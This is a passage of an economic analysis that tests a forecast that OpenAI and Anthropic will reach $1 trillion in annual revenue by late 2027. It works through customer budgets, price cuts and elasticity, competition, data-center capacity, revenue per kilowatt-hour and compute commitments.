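One person could spend that much only by directing a great many agents. Aschenbrenner envisions "highly persistent multi-agent" (HPMA) systems. Today's typical agent needs instructions and corrections at every step. In an HPMA system, hundreds of agents work for days or weeks without stopping, while a permanent manager agent divides up the tasks and separate groups of agents pass results to each other. A company might have one group researching a market while another develops the product and a third analyzes the data. The largest example in 虎嗅网's list is a cluster of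 about 10,000 agents at OpenAI, which Aschenbrenner credits with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

A customer could reasonably pay $20 million for the work of 100 people who would cost $200,000 each, but that is an enormous price for help with one person's job. Apple, one of the world's most profitable companies, earns only about $2.4 million in revenue per employee.

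Big teams of agents do not always cost that much, either. In September Anthropic described a search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which labs price AI use, in 21 hours, Sacra reports. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest price Sacra lists, the search would have cost a customer about $10,500, or $4.4 million if it ran nonstop for a year. A person would need more than four such teams running nonstop to spend $20 million a year, though coding agents may use tokens much faster.

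Aschenbrenner's main evidence is that some Anthropic researchers already use Claude this intensively. 虎嗅网 puts their use at $2.2 million per person per month, or $26 million a year, and says the company's internal use is worth more than its payroll. It apparently puts the equivalent for OpenAI at $380,000 a month. At the OpenAI rate, about 220,000 people would spend $1 trillion a year.

The Anthropic figure probably does not apply to the whole staff. 虎嗅网 also reports that about a third of Claude's inference (running finished models rather than training new ones) is for Anthropic itself. If customers pay $81 billion a year for the other two-thirds, Anthropic's share would be worth about $40 billion at the same prices. That would cover roughly 1,500 people at $26 million each, but Anthropic appears to have at least twice that many employees.

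More importantly, these amounts are list prices, which Anthropic's researchers do not pay. Aschenbrenner puts the company's gross margin on inference at about 86%, so $20 million of use costs Anthropic about $2.8 million to provide. Its researchers have shown that Claude is worth $2.8 million a year to Anthropic, but an outside customer paying list price for the same use would have to find it worth about seven times as much.

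Using list prices is reasonable when computing capacity is scarce, because Anthropic then gives up sales whenever its staff use Claude, and the cost is closer to what customers would have paid. This holds only if customers would have bought all of that capacity at full price. Anthropic also has a reason to spend so heavily that few other employers share, because its researchers use Claude to build the next Claude, and a small improvement in that work can raise the company's entire revenue.

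Aschenbrenner's own fund is the only outside customer whose bill he gives. It runs hundreds of copies of Claude that share a task board, and on 18 November it was spending about $18 million a year, based on the previous 30 days. The fund is run by one of the most enthusiastic believers in AI, yet the whole firm spends less than this route requires from one of its 50,000 users. Its spending had fallen by about a fifth from a peak of $23 million a year. The fall could have many causes, including cheaper models, but the route needs bills like this one to keep rising.

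Investment firms could become big customers, since one good trade can pay for a year of agents. Drug companies, chip designers and other AI developers could too. 虎嗅网 objects that Aschenbrenner offers no data on whether other organizations can copy the way a leading lab uses AI. The fund's bill and Anthropic's internal use don't provide that data either.

### What Anthropic's customers spend now

On 30 September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from more than 950. More than 1,900 of them exceeded $1 million and about 250 exceeded $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If 50,000 companies each paid $20 million, the labs would need at least 200 times as many customers above $10 million as Anthropic has now.

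Sacra reports that large customers accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue over those twelve months. They spent an average of about $2.2 million each, while some 40 million smaller customers averaged about $230. The five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion each. Without them, the average large customer probably spent about $1.5 million.

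Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now pay, as a group, about nine times what they paid then. Customers who left count as zero, and those who joined since are excluded. Before the filing, the data company PitchBook had estimated 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. If the retention figure covers a similar period, customers who were already paying then account for around three-quarters of current sales. But some of those customers resell Claude inside their own products. When a coding app signs up thousands of new users, its higher payments to Anthropic look like increased spending by one existing customer.

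Another year of 900% retention would take Anthropic from $81 billion to about $730 billion with no new customers. That is within Aschenbrenner's base case for the company. He is in effect expecting Anthropic's customers to increase their spending ninefold again, starting from far larger bills. A company that went from $200,000 to $1.8 million last year would have to go to about $16 million, a much larger increase in dollars.

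The table assumes that large customers would supply 74% of the $1 trillion, the same share as at Anthropic. They would then have to pay the two labs a combined $740 billion a year.

| Number of large customers | Average each would pay per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 11,900 | $62 million | As many as Anthropic has now |
| 50,000 | $15 million | About four times as many |
| 148,000 | $5 million | Roughly what Anthropic's pay at October's rate |
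| 340,000 | $2.2 million | What Anthropic's paid on average over the past twelve months |

The row with 50,000 customers is probably the most realistic of these, but companies would find it hard to spend that much as a share of wages. To spend $15 million on AI at 3.3% of white-collar pay, a company would need a white-collar payroll of about $450 million, or 4,500 people at $100,000 each. Fifty thousand companies of that size would employ about three-quarters of the world's white-collar workforce, measured by pay. If they spent 10%, as Aschenbrenner assumes for coding, they would need to employ only a quarter of it.

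### Whether budgets can grow fast enough

With steady growth, customers would pay the two labs around $500 billion over 2027. In 2026 they will have paid about $100 billion, counting both labs' revenue gross. Many companies set next year's budget in the autumn, so much of the increase would have to be in budgets they are approving now, or come from overspending those budgets.

Customers can easily overspend because most do not buy a fixed amount. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is secondhand and the amount is hard to believe. If it is true, one mistake temporarily added about $6 billion to Anthropic's run-rate, which was $47 billion in late May.

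Customers can cut back just as easily. Many of Anthropic's big customers have no long-term contract, according to a Reuters report cited in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程浅, 2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, equal to only about two months of sales at October's rate. Anthropic may also lose revenue by cutting off customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms. It estimates that such customers supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

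Companies were already complaining about their AI bills in June, when Axios described the pushback as a challenge for every lab, especially Anthropic, which depends most on business customers. Companies still spent much more over the summer, but the *Journal*'s report on OpenAI's flat autumn suggests that the complaints may have started to affect spending.

Even if every business in Ramp's index paid for AI, the average customer would have to spend nearly four times as much for the labs to reach a $1 trillion run-rate. In August, 56.1% of businesses in the index, which is based on card payments and invoices, paid for AI, only 0.4 percentage points more than in July, Fortune reports. If the rest started paying, the number of customers would rise by a factor of 1.8, but the labs need revenue to rise by a factor of 6.7. In practice, existing customers would have to increase their spending even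 more, because companies that have not yet bought AI are unlikely to become its heaviest users.

Ramp counts how many businesses pay, which is a poor guide to how much they are willing to pay. The summer's results suggest that a minority of customers can raise total spending very quickly even when adoption hardly moves. For the labs to reach $1 trillion by December 2027, that minority would have to keep increasing its spending at close to last year's pace, or companies in law, finance and other fields would have to start buying agents as eagerly as software companies did.

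## Falling prices and competition

The labs keep cutting their prices, so customers can use far more AI without paying much more. Revenue is the average price multiplied by the amount customers use, and the forecast requires revenue to grow 5.1-fold a year. If the average price halves in a year, use has to grow about tenfold to meet the forecast.

| Change in average price over a year | Growth in use needed for 5.1-fold revenue |
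|---|---|
| Doubles | 2.6 times |
| None | 5.1 times |
| Falls 20% | 6.4 times |
| Halves | 10 times |
| Falls 80% | 26 times |

Economists describe how strongly customers respond to prices with price elasticity, the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price, ignoring the minus sign. A price cut raises revenue only if elasticity is above 1. If elasticity is constant, the effect of a large cut is

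new revenue / old revenue = (new price / old price)^(1 − elasticity)

Halving the price lowers revenue by 29% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it by 41% at 1.5. For a halving alone to raise revenue 5.1-fold, elasticity would have to be about 3.4, which would be extraordinary for a whole market. At an elasticity of 1.5, better models, new customers and new uses would still have to multiply revenue by 3.6.

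Demand for a single lab's products is usually more elastic than demand across the market, because a lower price also attracts rivals' customers. Those customers add to the revenue counted in the forecast only if they come from outside the two labs.

### The cuts of 22 September

Labs charge one rate per million tokens for the text a customer sends (input) and a higher rate for the text the model writes (output). On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output, half the price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, down from $0.20 and $1.20. OpenAI confirmed these prices are permanent, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

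The previous prices were already discounted. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) lists the cuts since June, when output cost $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $6 for GPT-5.6 Luna. In three months, the price fell by two-thirds for Sol and by 92% for Luna.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at token prices of $4 and $20, 20% below those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports a larger saving of 40% on typical workloads. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and Opus 5.5 uses fewer, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026).

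Anthropic also cut the price of cache reads by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. Cache reads are text the lab has already processed, which it bills at a discount. Agents generate many of them because they resend the whole conversation at every step, and Woolf estimates that they make up 96–99% of token use in agent coding. If 97% of a job's tokens are cache reads, 2% are new input and 1% are output, a million tokens cost about $0.84 with Opus 5 and $0.47 with Opus 5.5. The customer then saves 43% even if the new model uses just as many tokens.

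The saving also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a problem. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 5's best score for a little over a fifth of the cost. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 cost more to run than Opus 5 and used about 119,000 tokens per task, up from 73,000. Customers can use the improvement to pay less or to get better results, and Anthropic's revenue depends on which they choose.

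OpenAI also advertises savings per task. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) repeats the company's claim that GPT-6 Sol beat Opus 5 on a test of business workflows at 9% of the cost. But Anthropic replaced Opus 5 that same day.

### Revenue after the cuts

Total spending has risen while prices have fallen. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many companies' models, found that the average cost per token had dropped to 43.3% of its April level while total spending grew, Woolf reports, so use must have risen more than 2.3-fold in about six months. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that the trading firm Citadel Securities also found that cheaper tokens were increasing use and that overall spending was rising.

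This is encouraging for the forecast, but it doesn't prove that elasticity is above 1. The models also improved over those months, and Vercel may have gained customers. Either would have raised spending even if prices had stayed the same.

The labs' revenue is even harder to interpret. After OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices on the same day, Anthropic's run-rate grew 14% in October, while OpenAI's stayed flat for two months. If Anthropic's average price fell by 20%, its customers' use must have risen by about 43%. But its average price isn't public, and Opus is only one of its products. Subscribers also pay a monthly fee that doesn't depend on token prices, and Anthropic raised their usage limits instead of lowering the fee. OpenAI's flat revenue could mean that use rose just enough to offset the lower prices, or that few customers switched to the cheaper models and their use hardly changed.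 Working out how use changed at each lab would require its token sales and average prices before and after the cuts.

### Price war or pricing power

Kharazian, the economist at Ramp, thinks a price war is making it harder for the labs to profit from AI. He told Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, that this is happening because businesses are moving to cheaper models and the labs are cutting prices on their most expensive ones. He disagreed with optimists who expect better models to cost more because they are worth more, saying "that is not how normal technology makes it to market."

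His argument is stronger about profit than about revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute the September price cuts to more efficient models and systems. If their costs fell as much as their prices, their margins did not shrink. Even if margins shrank, revenue could reach $1 trillion if use grew fast enough.

Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to keep their pricing power. According to 凤凰网, he likens them to jet-engine makers and likens companies that build products on their models to airlines. Airlines fly similar planes on the same routes and compete on fares, while very few companies can build a new engine. In 晓静's account, each generation of AI becomes cheap, but the next one creates a new market by doing work that was impossible before.

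The forecast depends heavily on that new work. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 each year. If prices fell tenfold, the work that now brings the two labs $149 billion would in a year bring in about $15 billion, unless customers did more of it. Nicolas accepts that every model becomes a commodity but argues that a lab can keep earning well by staying ahead.

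Some evidence suggests that AI labs can raise prices. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April at about twice the token price of GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). Better models also seem to make new work possible. Anthropic says a tester used Opus 5.5 to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that would have taken an engineering team weeks.

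But high prices have not lasted long. Opus 5.5 undercut Claude Fable 5.1 three weeks after Fable's release, and GPT-6.1 Sol undercut GPT-6 Astra within four weeks of Astra's. GPT-6 Sol costs less than GPT-5.4 did before April's price increase. A lab that can charge a premium for only a month has to keep finding new work that customers will pay extra for.

The jet-engine comparison also fails because AI customers can usually switch suppliers more easily than airlines can. An airline typically depends on the engine's maker for parts and maintenance for decades. A developer can often try a rival's model by changing one setting, as Woolf points out. Switching may be harder for large companies, which have to test a new model and approve its supplier, but few are tied to a lab the way an airline is tied to its engine maker.

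### The need for few competitors

The technology investor Gavin Baker praised the letter but argued that all of the fund's main bets depend on a few leading labs keeping their pricing power. He said stronger competition could quickly push AI prices down towards cost (reported by 凤凰网).

If Anthropic's gross margin on inference is about 86%, as the letter's figures suggest, running its models costs about $14 for every $100 of sales. If competition pushed both labs' prices down to the cost of running their models, customers would have to use about 48 times as much AI by the end of 2027 for revenue to reach $1 trillion. Prices are unlikely to fall that far while the labs also have to pay for training, but they could fall by half and still leave a large gross margin.

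Baker had earlier worried about the opposite. In 龙's *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker：所有人都在担心AI过度建设，但真正的风险可能是建设不足*, he warns that a shortage of computing capacity could make AI much more expensive, and mentions investor Marc Andreessen's suggestion that token prices might rise tenfold. The two worries are compatible. When capacity is short, even labs with many competitors can charge high prices, because none of them can serve everyone who wants AI. The number of competing labs affects prices much more once capacity is plentiful.

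A shortage of computing capacity might also limit the number of competitors. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) discusses the view that the two labs earn more from computing capacity than others do and can therefore outbid everyone else for it. That would make the forecast more likely to come true, but it assumes that the two labs keep earning more.

### If AI erodes Nvidia's advantage

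Aschenbrenner thinks Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, may not survive the next few years in its present form. In his view, AI will be able to design chips and write software as well as Nvidia's engineers, so their expertise will no longer protect the company. Critics cited by 凤凰网 object that the same reasoning applies to AI labs. If AI makes engineering expertise cheap, competitors can use that expertise to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

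The best reply is that the labs can use the most capable AI in their own research before anyone else can buy it. If AI speeds up research, that head start could grow. Nvidia has no such advantage if other companies build the AI that designs chips.

The labs also sell their models, which weakens this reply. A competitor can pay for Claude and have it write training code, though Anthropic's terms may restrict some uses of this kind. The labs' lead would have to come from unreleased models, or from things competitors can't easily copy with AI, such as computing capacity and customer relationships.

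Still, the objection is more damaging to the fund's long-term bet on Anthropic than to the revenue forecast. For the forecast to hold, OpenAI and Anthropic need to stay ahead only until December 2027. They could reach $1 trillion and then lose their advantage, as Aschenbrenner expects Nvidia to lose its own.

### Rivals and their prices

Many companies already sell AI for less than the two labs charge for their flagship models. The table shows prices per million tokens in September 2026. Franzen collected most of them, and the two flagship prices come from Woolf.

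| Model | Company | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until the end of 2026 | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| Grok 4.7, shorter prompts | xAI | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
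| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI and Anthropic | $10.00 | $50.00 |

OpenAI has matched the prices of the cheapest competitors at the bottom of the market, but prices differ widely higher up. Output from Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much as output from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A weaker model with lower token prices may not be cheaper for a given job, because it may need more attempts or fail altogether. Not all prices are falling. Google plans to double Gemini 3.8 Flash's price in January.

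The Chinese company DeepSeek is known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading closed ones. That gap matters for work that only the newest models can do, but much less for work that last spring's models already did well.

Open-weight models can lower the labs' revenue without taking any of their customers. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models don't need to win market share to set the price. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July seems to be an example. Woolf notes that OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task suggests Luna would otherwise have lost to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6* attributes the lower prices to years of improvements in building and running its models. Both explanations can be true, since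 efficiency made the cut affordable and competition gave OpenAI a reason to pass on the savings.

Large American companies are adding to the pressure. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model to reach the frontier, and three days later gave away Muse Spark Open, which can run on two high-end desktop computers. Patience doubts that Meta can sell Muse Wonder effectively, because it has no cloud business or enterprise sales force. Google has both. Its Neon model, released in late November, is gaining share on OpenRouter, and Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December, Forlini reports. Google also cut its entry-level consumer subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026).

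### Where lost revenue goes

When a customer switches from one AI lab to another, some of the revenue that the first lab loses stays within the forecast's total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes a report by The Information that the software company Rippling moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI, and that OpenAI has offered discounts to customers such as the coding company Replit. If OpenAI won a customer that pays Anthropic $10 million a year by charging 30% less, the two labs' combined annual revenue would fall by only $3 million.

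If Google wins the same customer at the same discount, the two labs lose $10 million in sales but the industry loses only $3 million. If the customer instead runs a free model on its own computers, AI companies lose all $10 million, though makers of chips and computers may earn some of it.

The whole market can therefore grow without the forecast coming true. Mills reports that Morgan Stanley considers Chinese competition good for AI because cheaper models bring in more customers and increase demand for computing. That may benefit companies that sell computing capacity, but it helps the forecast only if enough of the new spending goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If their share of the generative AI market fell from a little over half to 40%, the market would have to reach $2.5 trillion a year for the two labs together to reach $1 trillion.

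## Whether there is enough computing capacity

The labs can increase revenue by running more computers or by earning more from each one. Electricity use separates the two:

revenue = kilowatt-hours used × revenue per kilowatt-hour

A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If it earned $1 for each kilowatt-hour it used, its revenue for the year would be $8.76 billion.

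According to 虎嗅网, Aschenbrenner puts revenue per kilowatt-hour in the letter at $1.30 for OpenAI and $2.70 for Anthropic, compared with $0.15 for Bitcoin mining. The labs' averages include electricity for training models and for internal work, which bring in no money directly. The figure is $11 for computing that serves only paying customers. The letter also shows capacity in service growing from 0.5 gigawatts in 2024 to 7.5 gigawatts in 2026, but 虎嗅网 doesn't specify whose capacity this is.

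### Whose capacity the letter counts

The 7.5 gigawatts is almost certainly the combined capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic. At $2.70 of revenue per kilowatt-hour, Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate implies 3.4 gigawatts. At $1.30, OpenAI's net run-rate of $50 billion implies 4.4 gigawatts. The total is 7.8 gigawatts, which is close to 7.5.

The 7.5 gigawatts would not make sense as a worldwide total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world total were 7.5 gigawatts, OpenAI's share would be about one gigawatt, which would earn it only about $11 billion a year at $1.30 per kilowatt-hour.

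Other estimates of Anthropic's capacity are higher. Parekh cites Measured AI, a newsletter about data-center construction, which projects 5 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2026. The 5 gigawatts may be a year-end figure, and it may count total power rather than usable computing. A new campus in Louisiana, for example, will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing. At that ratio, 3.4 gigawatts of computing would need about 4.6 gigawatts of power.

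The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue per kilowatt-hour is partly due to accounting. Counting OpenAI's revenue gross, as Anthropic counts its own, would raise OpenAI's figure from $1.30 to about $1.77 and close a third of the gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also notes that it is debatable whether a lab's capacity includes the cloud partners' computers that run its models. If Aschenbrenner counts the full price of partner sales but leaves out the partners' computers, his estimate of Anthropic's revenue per kilowatt-hour is too high.

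### What $1 trillion requires

| Revenue per kilowatt-hour | What the figure represents | Capacity needed for $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | OpenAI's average | 88 gigawatts |
| $2.00 | The two labs' average, with OpenAI net | 57 gigawatts |
| $2.70 | Anthropic's average | 42 gigawatts |
| $11.00 | Computing for paying customers only | 10 gigawatts |

If capacity triples to 22.5 gigawatts by the end of 2027, the labs will need to average about $5 of revenue per kilowatt-hour to reach a $1 trillion run-rate. They now average about $2, or $2.27 with both labs' revenue counted gross, so the average would have to more than double in fourteen months.

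Revenue per kilowatt-hour has probably risen much more slowly than that so far. From the end of 2024 to October 2026, the labs' combined run-rate grew twentyfold, from $6.5 billion to $131 billion. If the letter's 0.5 gigawatts is also for the end of 2024, capacity grew fifteenfold, so revenue per kilowatt-hour rose by only about a third. If the 0.5 gigawatts is for the middle of 2024, when revenue was lower, revenue per kilowatt-hour more than doubled, but over more than two years.

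### Capacity by the end of 2027

Measured AI projects that Anthropic will have 9.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. OpenAI would then need 13 gigawatts, three times what it seems to have now, for the two labs to have 22.5 at the end of 2027. If OpenAI's capacity instead grows at the rate projected for Anthropic, roughly doubling in a year, the two will have about 18 gigawatts and will need to earn $6.30 per kilowatt-hour to reach a $1 trillion run-rate.

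Even 9.5 gigawatts may be optimistic. *How AI is powered* (2026), Better Data Center Project's study of Anthropic's electricity supply, reports that the company had contracted 15 gigawatts by October 2026. The researchers could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that to specific sites, which they expect to be running in 2028. Large contracts can take years to deliver. For example, Anthropic's agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts, of which Anthropic expected nearly one gigawatt by the end of 2026.

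If Anthropic has the 9.5 gigawatts that Measured AI expects and still earns $2.70 per kilowatt-hour, its run-rate would be about $225 billion, almost exactly where growth of 7.6% a month would take it. For its run-rate to fall within the investors' range of $120 billion to $200 billion, Anthropic would have to earn less per kilowatt-hour than it does now or have less capacity than Measured AI expects. This supports Aschenbrenner's complaint that investors are too cautious.

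Aschenbrenner's own figures would be much harder to reach with 9.5 gigawatts. His base case of $600 billion to $780 billion requires Anthropic to average $7.20 to $9.40 in revenue per kilowatt-hour across all the electricity it uses. If it earns $11 per kilowatt-hour spent serving paying customers, it would have to use 65% to 85% of its electricity to serve them. A run-rate of $1 trillion would require an average of $12, so Anthropic could not reach it at $11 even if it stopped all training and research.

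### Power, chips and memory

The labs would also need a large share of new data-center capacity. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), forecasts that annual additions of US capacity will grow from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 by 2030. At a constant growth rate, about 30 gigawatts would be added in 2027. A tripling requires 15 gigawatts, about half of that, though the labs can also use sites abroad. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he expects the two labs to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years.

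The American grid cannot add capacity fast enough for this construction, so data centers are increasingly generating their own power. Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US sites from 2028. On-site gas already accounts for about a quarter of the power that Better Data Center Project attributes to Anthropic's contracts. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that developers without maintenance expertise are breaking gas turbines and calling for help. Anthropic warns in its filing of fuel-price shocks and pipeline constraints. But Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues think reports of construction delays are overblown, and say developers got around the shortage of large turbines more easily than many had feared.

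A gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion or more, including buildings, power and networking, and chips are the largest part of that cost. Another 15 gigawatts would therefore cost at least $750 billion. Anthropic reduces its dependence on Nvidia by also using chips from Amazon and Google, but all of these chips need fast memory. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner expects memory to limit how efficiently AI systems run because AI agents keep a lot of context and intermediate data at hand. His fund owns shares in memory makers, so it would profit if he is right.

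### How a kilowatt-hour could earn more

The labs could use a larger share of their computers to serve customers. Dividing Anthropic's $2.70 by $11 suggests that only about a quarter of its electricity serves customers now. Another 15% goes to Anthropic's own use of Claude, which leaves about 60% for training and experiments. This split agrees with two other figures. It implies that internal use is a little over a third of all inference, close to the third that Aschenbrenner reports. It also implies that training is 2.4 times as large as customer inference, and Parekh reports that Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on inference this year.

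If both labs earned $11 from every kilowatt-hour used to serve customers, they could average $5 per kilowatt-hour overall by devoting 46% of their electricity to customers. That would leave a smaller share for research, on which Aschenbrenner's expected speed-up depends. Because capacity would still be growing, the labs could run more research than today, but less than if they kept research's current share. In the same podcast, the Patels discuss the opposite shift, from inference to training, as AI gets closer to improving itself.

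The figure of $11 per kilowatt-hour is also uncertain. It implies that Anthropic uses about 0.84 gigawatts to serve customers, which is within the range of 0.5 to 1 gigawatt estimated in a LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*. But investors and analysts cited by Parekh expect the Louisiana campus to earn about $1.3 billion a month if Anthropic uses all of it for inference. That is only $5.40 per kilowatt-hour of power drawn, or $7.30 per kilowatt-hour of usable computing. Similarly, Dylan Patel says in *Revenue per megawatt* that Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt, or $5.70 per kilowatt-hour.

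At $5.40, the labs would need 21 gigawatts just to serve customers. Even if they tripled their capacity, they would have almost nothing left for training.

More efficient models can also raise revenue per kilowatt-hour. If a new model does the same job with half the electricity and the price stays the same, revenue per kilowatt-hour doubles. But competition may force the lab to halve the price too, in which case revenue per kilowatt-hour doesn't change.

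Aschenbrenner relies most on AI doing more valuable work. In 晓静's account, he expects revenue per kilowatt-hour to rise from $1–2 in the past to $5–10 when AI works like a virtual intern, and eventually to hundreds of dollars when it does the work of top professionals. To reach $1 trillion, labs would need to average only $5, the bottom of the intern range, but that average has to cover all the electricity they use for training too.

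Anthropic's latest accounts do not show such a rise. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) calculates that the company spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Much of the increase came from $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. So Anthropic may have earned as much revenue per kilowatt-hour as before but paid more for the computing.

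### Commitments and borrowing

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments are spread over almost two decades, though critics compare the total with Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030.

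The $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. That fits a near-doubling of capacity in 2027 much better than a revenue run-rate seven to ten times as high. The company could still buy more capacity at short notice, and its contracts may understate the demand it expects. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can pay its bills even if demand is lower than expected.

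Anthropic's computing commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. It could easily afford that if Aschenbrenner's base case is right, but not at today's revenue. Some contracts require it to pay even for capacity it does not use. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. OpenAI has not filed comparable accounts.

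Other companies pay for most of the construction. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic's promise to pay rent lets a developer borrow money for the building and chips, and the developer then repays its lenders from the rent. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans data centers of its own.

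This arrangement lets Anthropic expand without borrowing all the money itself, but its capacity depends on other companies' ability to borrow. According to Cape Fear Advisors, an earlier version of the filing listed $213.8 billion of commitments that either side could end or that depended on conditions such as a supplier getting financing. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027, so most of this capacity would probably arrive too late to affect the revenue forecast.

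The largest technology companies' capital spending has overtaken the cash from their operations, and they rely increasingly on debt and private credit, the head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, said in a September 2026 speech reported by 虎嗅网. Some AI financing is also circular, as when a chipmaker invests in a lab that then spends the money on its chips, which makes the companies involved harder to value. The same article cites a UBS estimate that such dealings between OpenAI and Nvidia account for about 13% of Nvidia's 2026 revenue.

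A credit squeeze in early 2027 could still reduce the capacity available that December, because some sites are built within months. The developer of the Louisiana campus started work in October 2026 and plans to have the first computers running by the second quarter of 2027. Anthropic is better protected from a squeeze than its suppliers. Aschenbrenner wrote in the letter that it had more than $200 billion in cash, which 凤凰网 lists as an error because the filing showed $131.9 billion on 30 September. But Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November, so the figure may have been right by the time he sent the letter.

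### Rental prices

Aschenbrenner expects the price of renting computers to rise many times over. The usual benchmark for rental prices is the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. According to 凤凰网, he writes that its short-term rent has risen from $1–2 an hour to more than $5 and will reach hundreds of dollars an hour. For 2029, his fund forecasts a rental price of $26 per kilowatt-hour, compared with a market expectation of $1.66.

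Market prices are much lower than Aschenbrenner's $26 per kilowatt-hour. The data firm Ornn put the price of renting an H100 at $3.10 an hour on 25 November, and traders on the prediction market Polymarket expected it to be $2.16 in December 2028. The Polymarket price equals $1.66 per kilowatt-hour if an H100 and its share of other equipment draw 1.3 kilowatts. At the same power draw, Aschenbrenner's figure equals about $34 an hour, eleven times Ornn's price.

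Newer chips cost more to rent. Polymarket odds shown by Macro Markets gave a 67% chance that the H200 would rent for more than $6 in December 2026. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the large price difference between them may mean that memory is scarce, as Aschenbrenner believes. However, the two prices may come from different kinds of contract.

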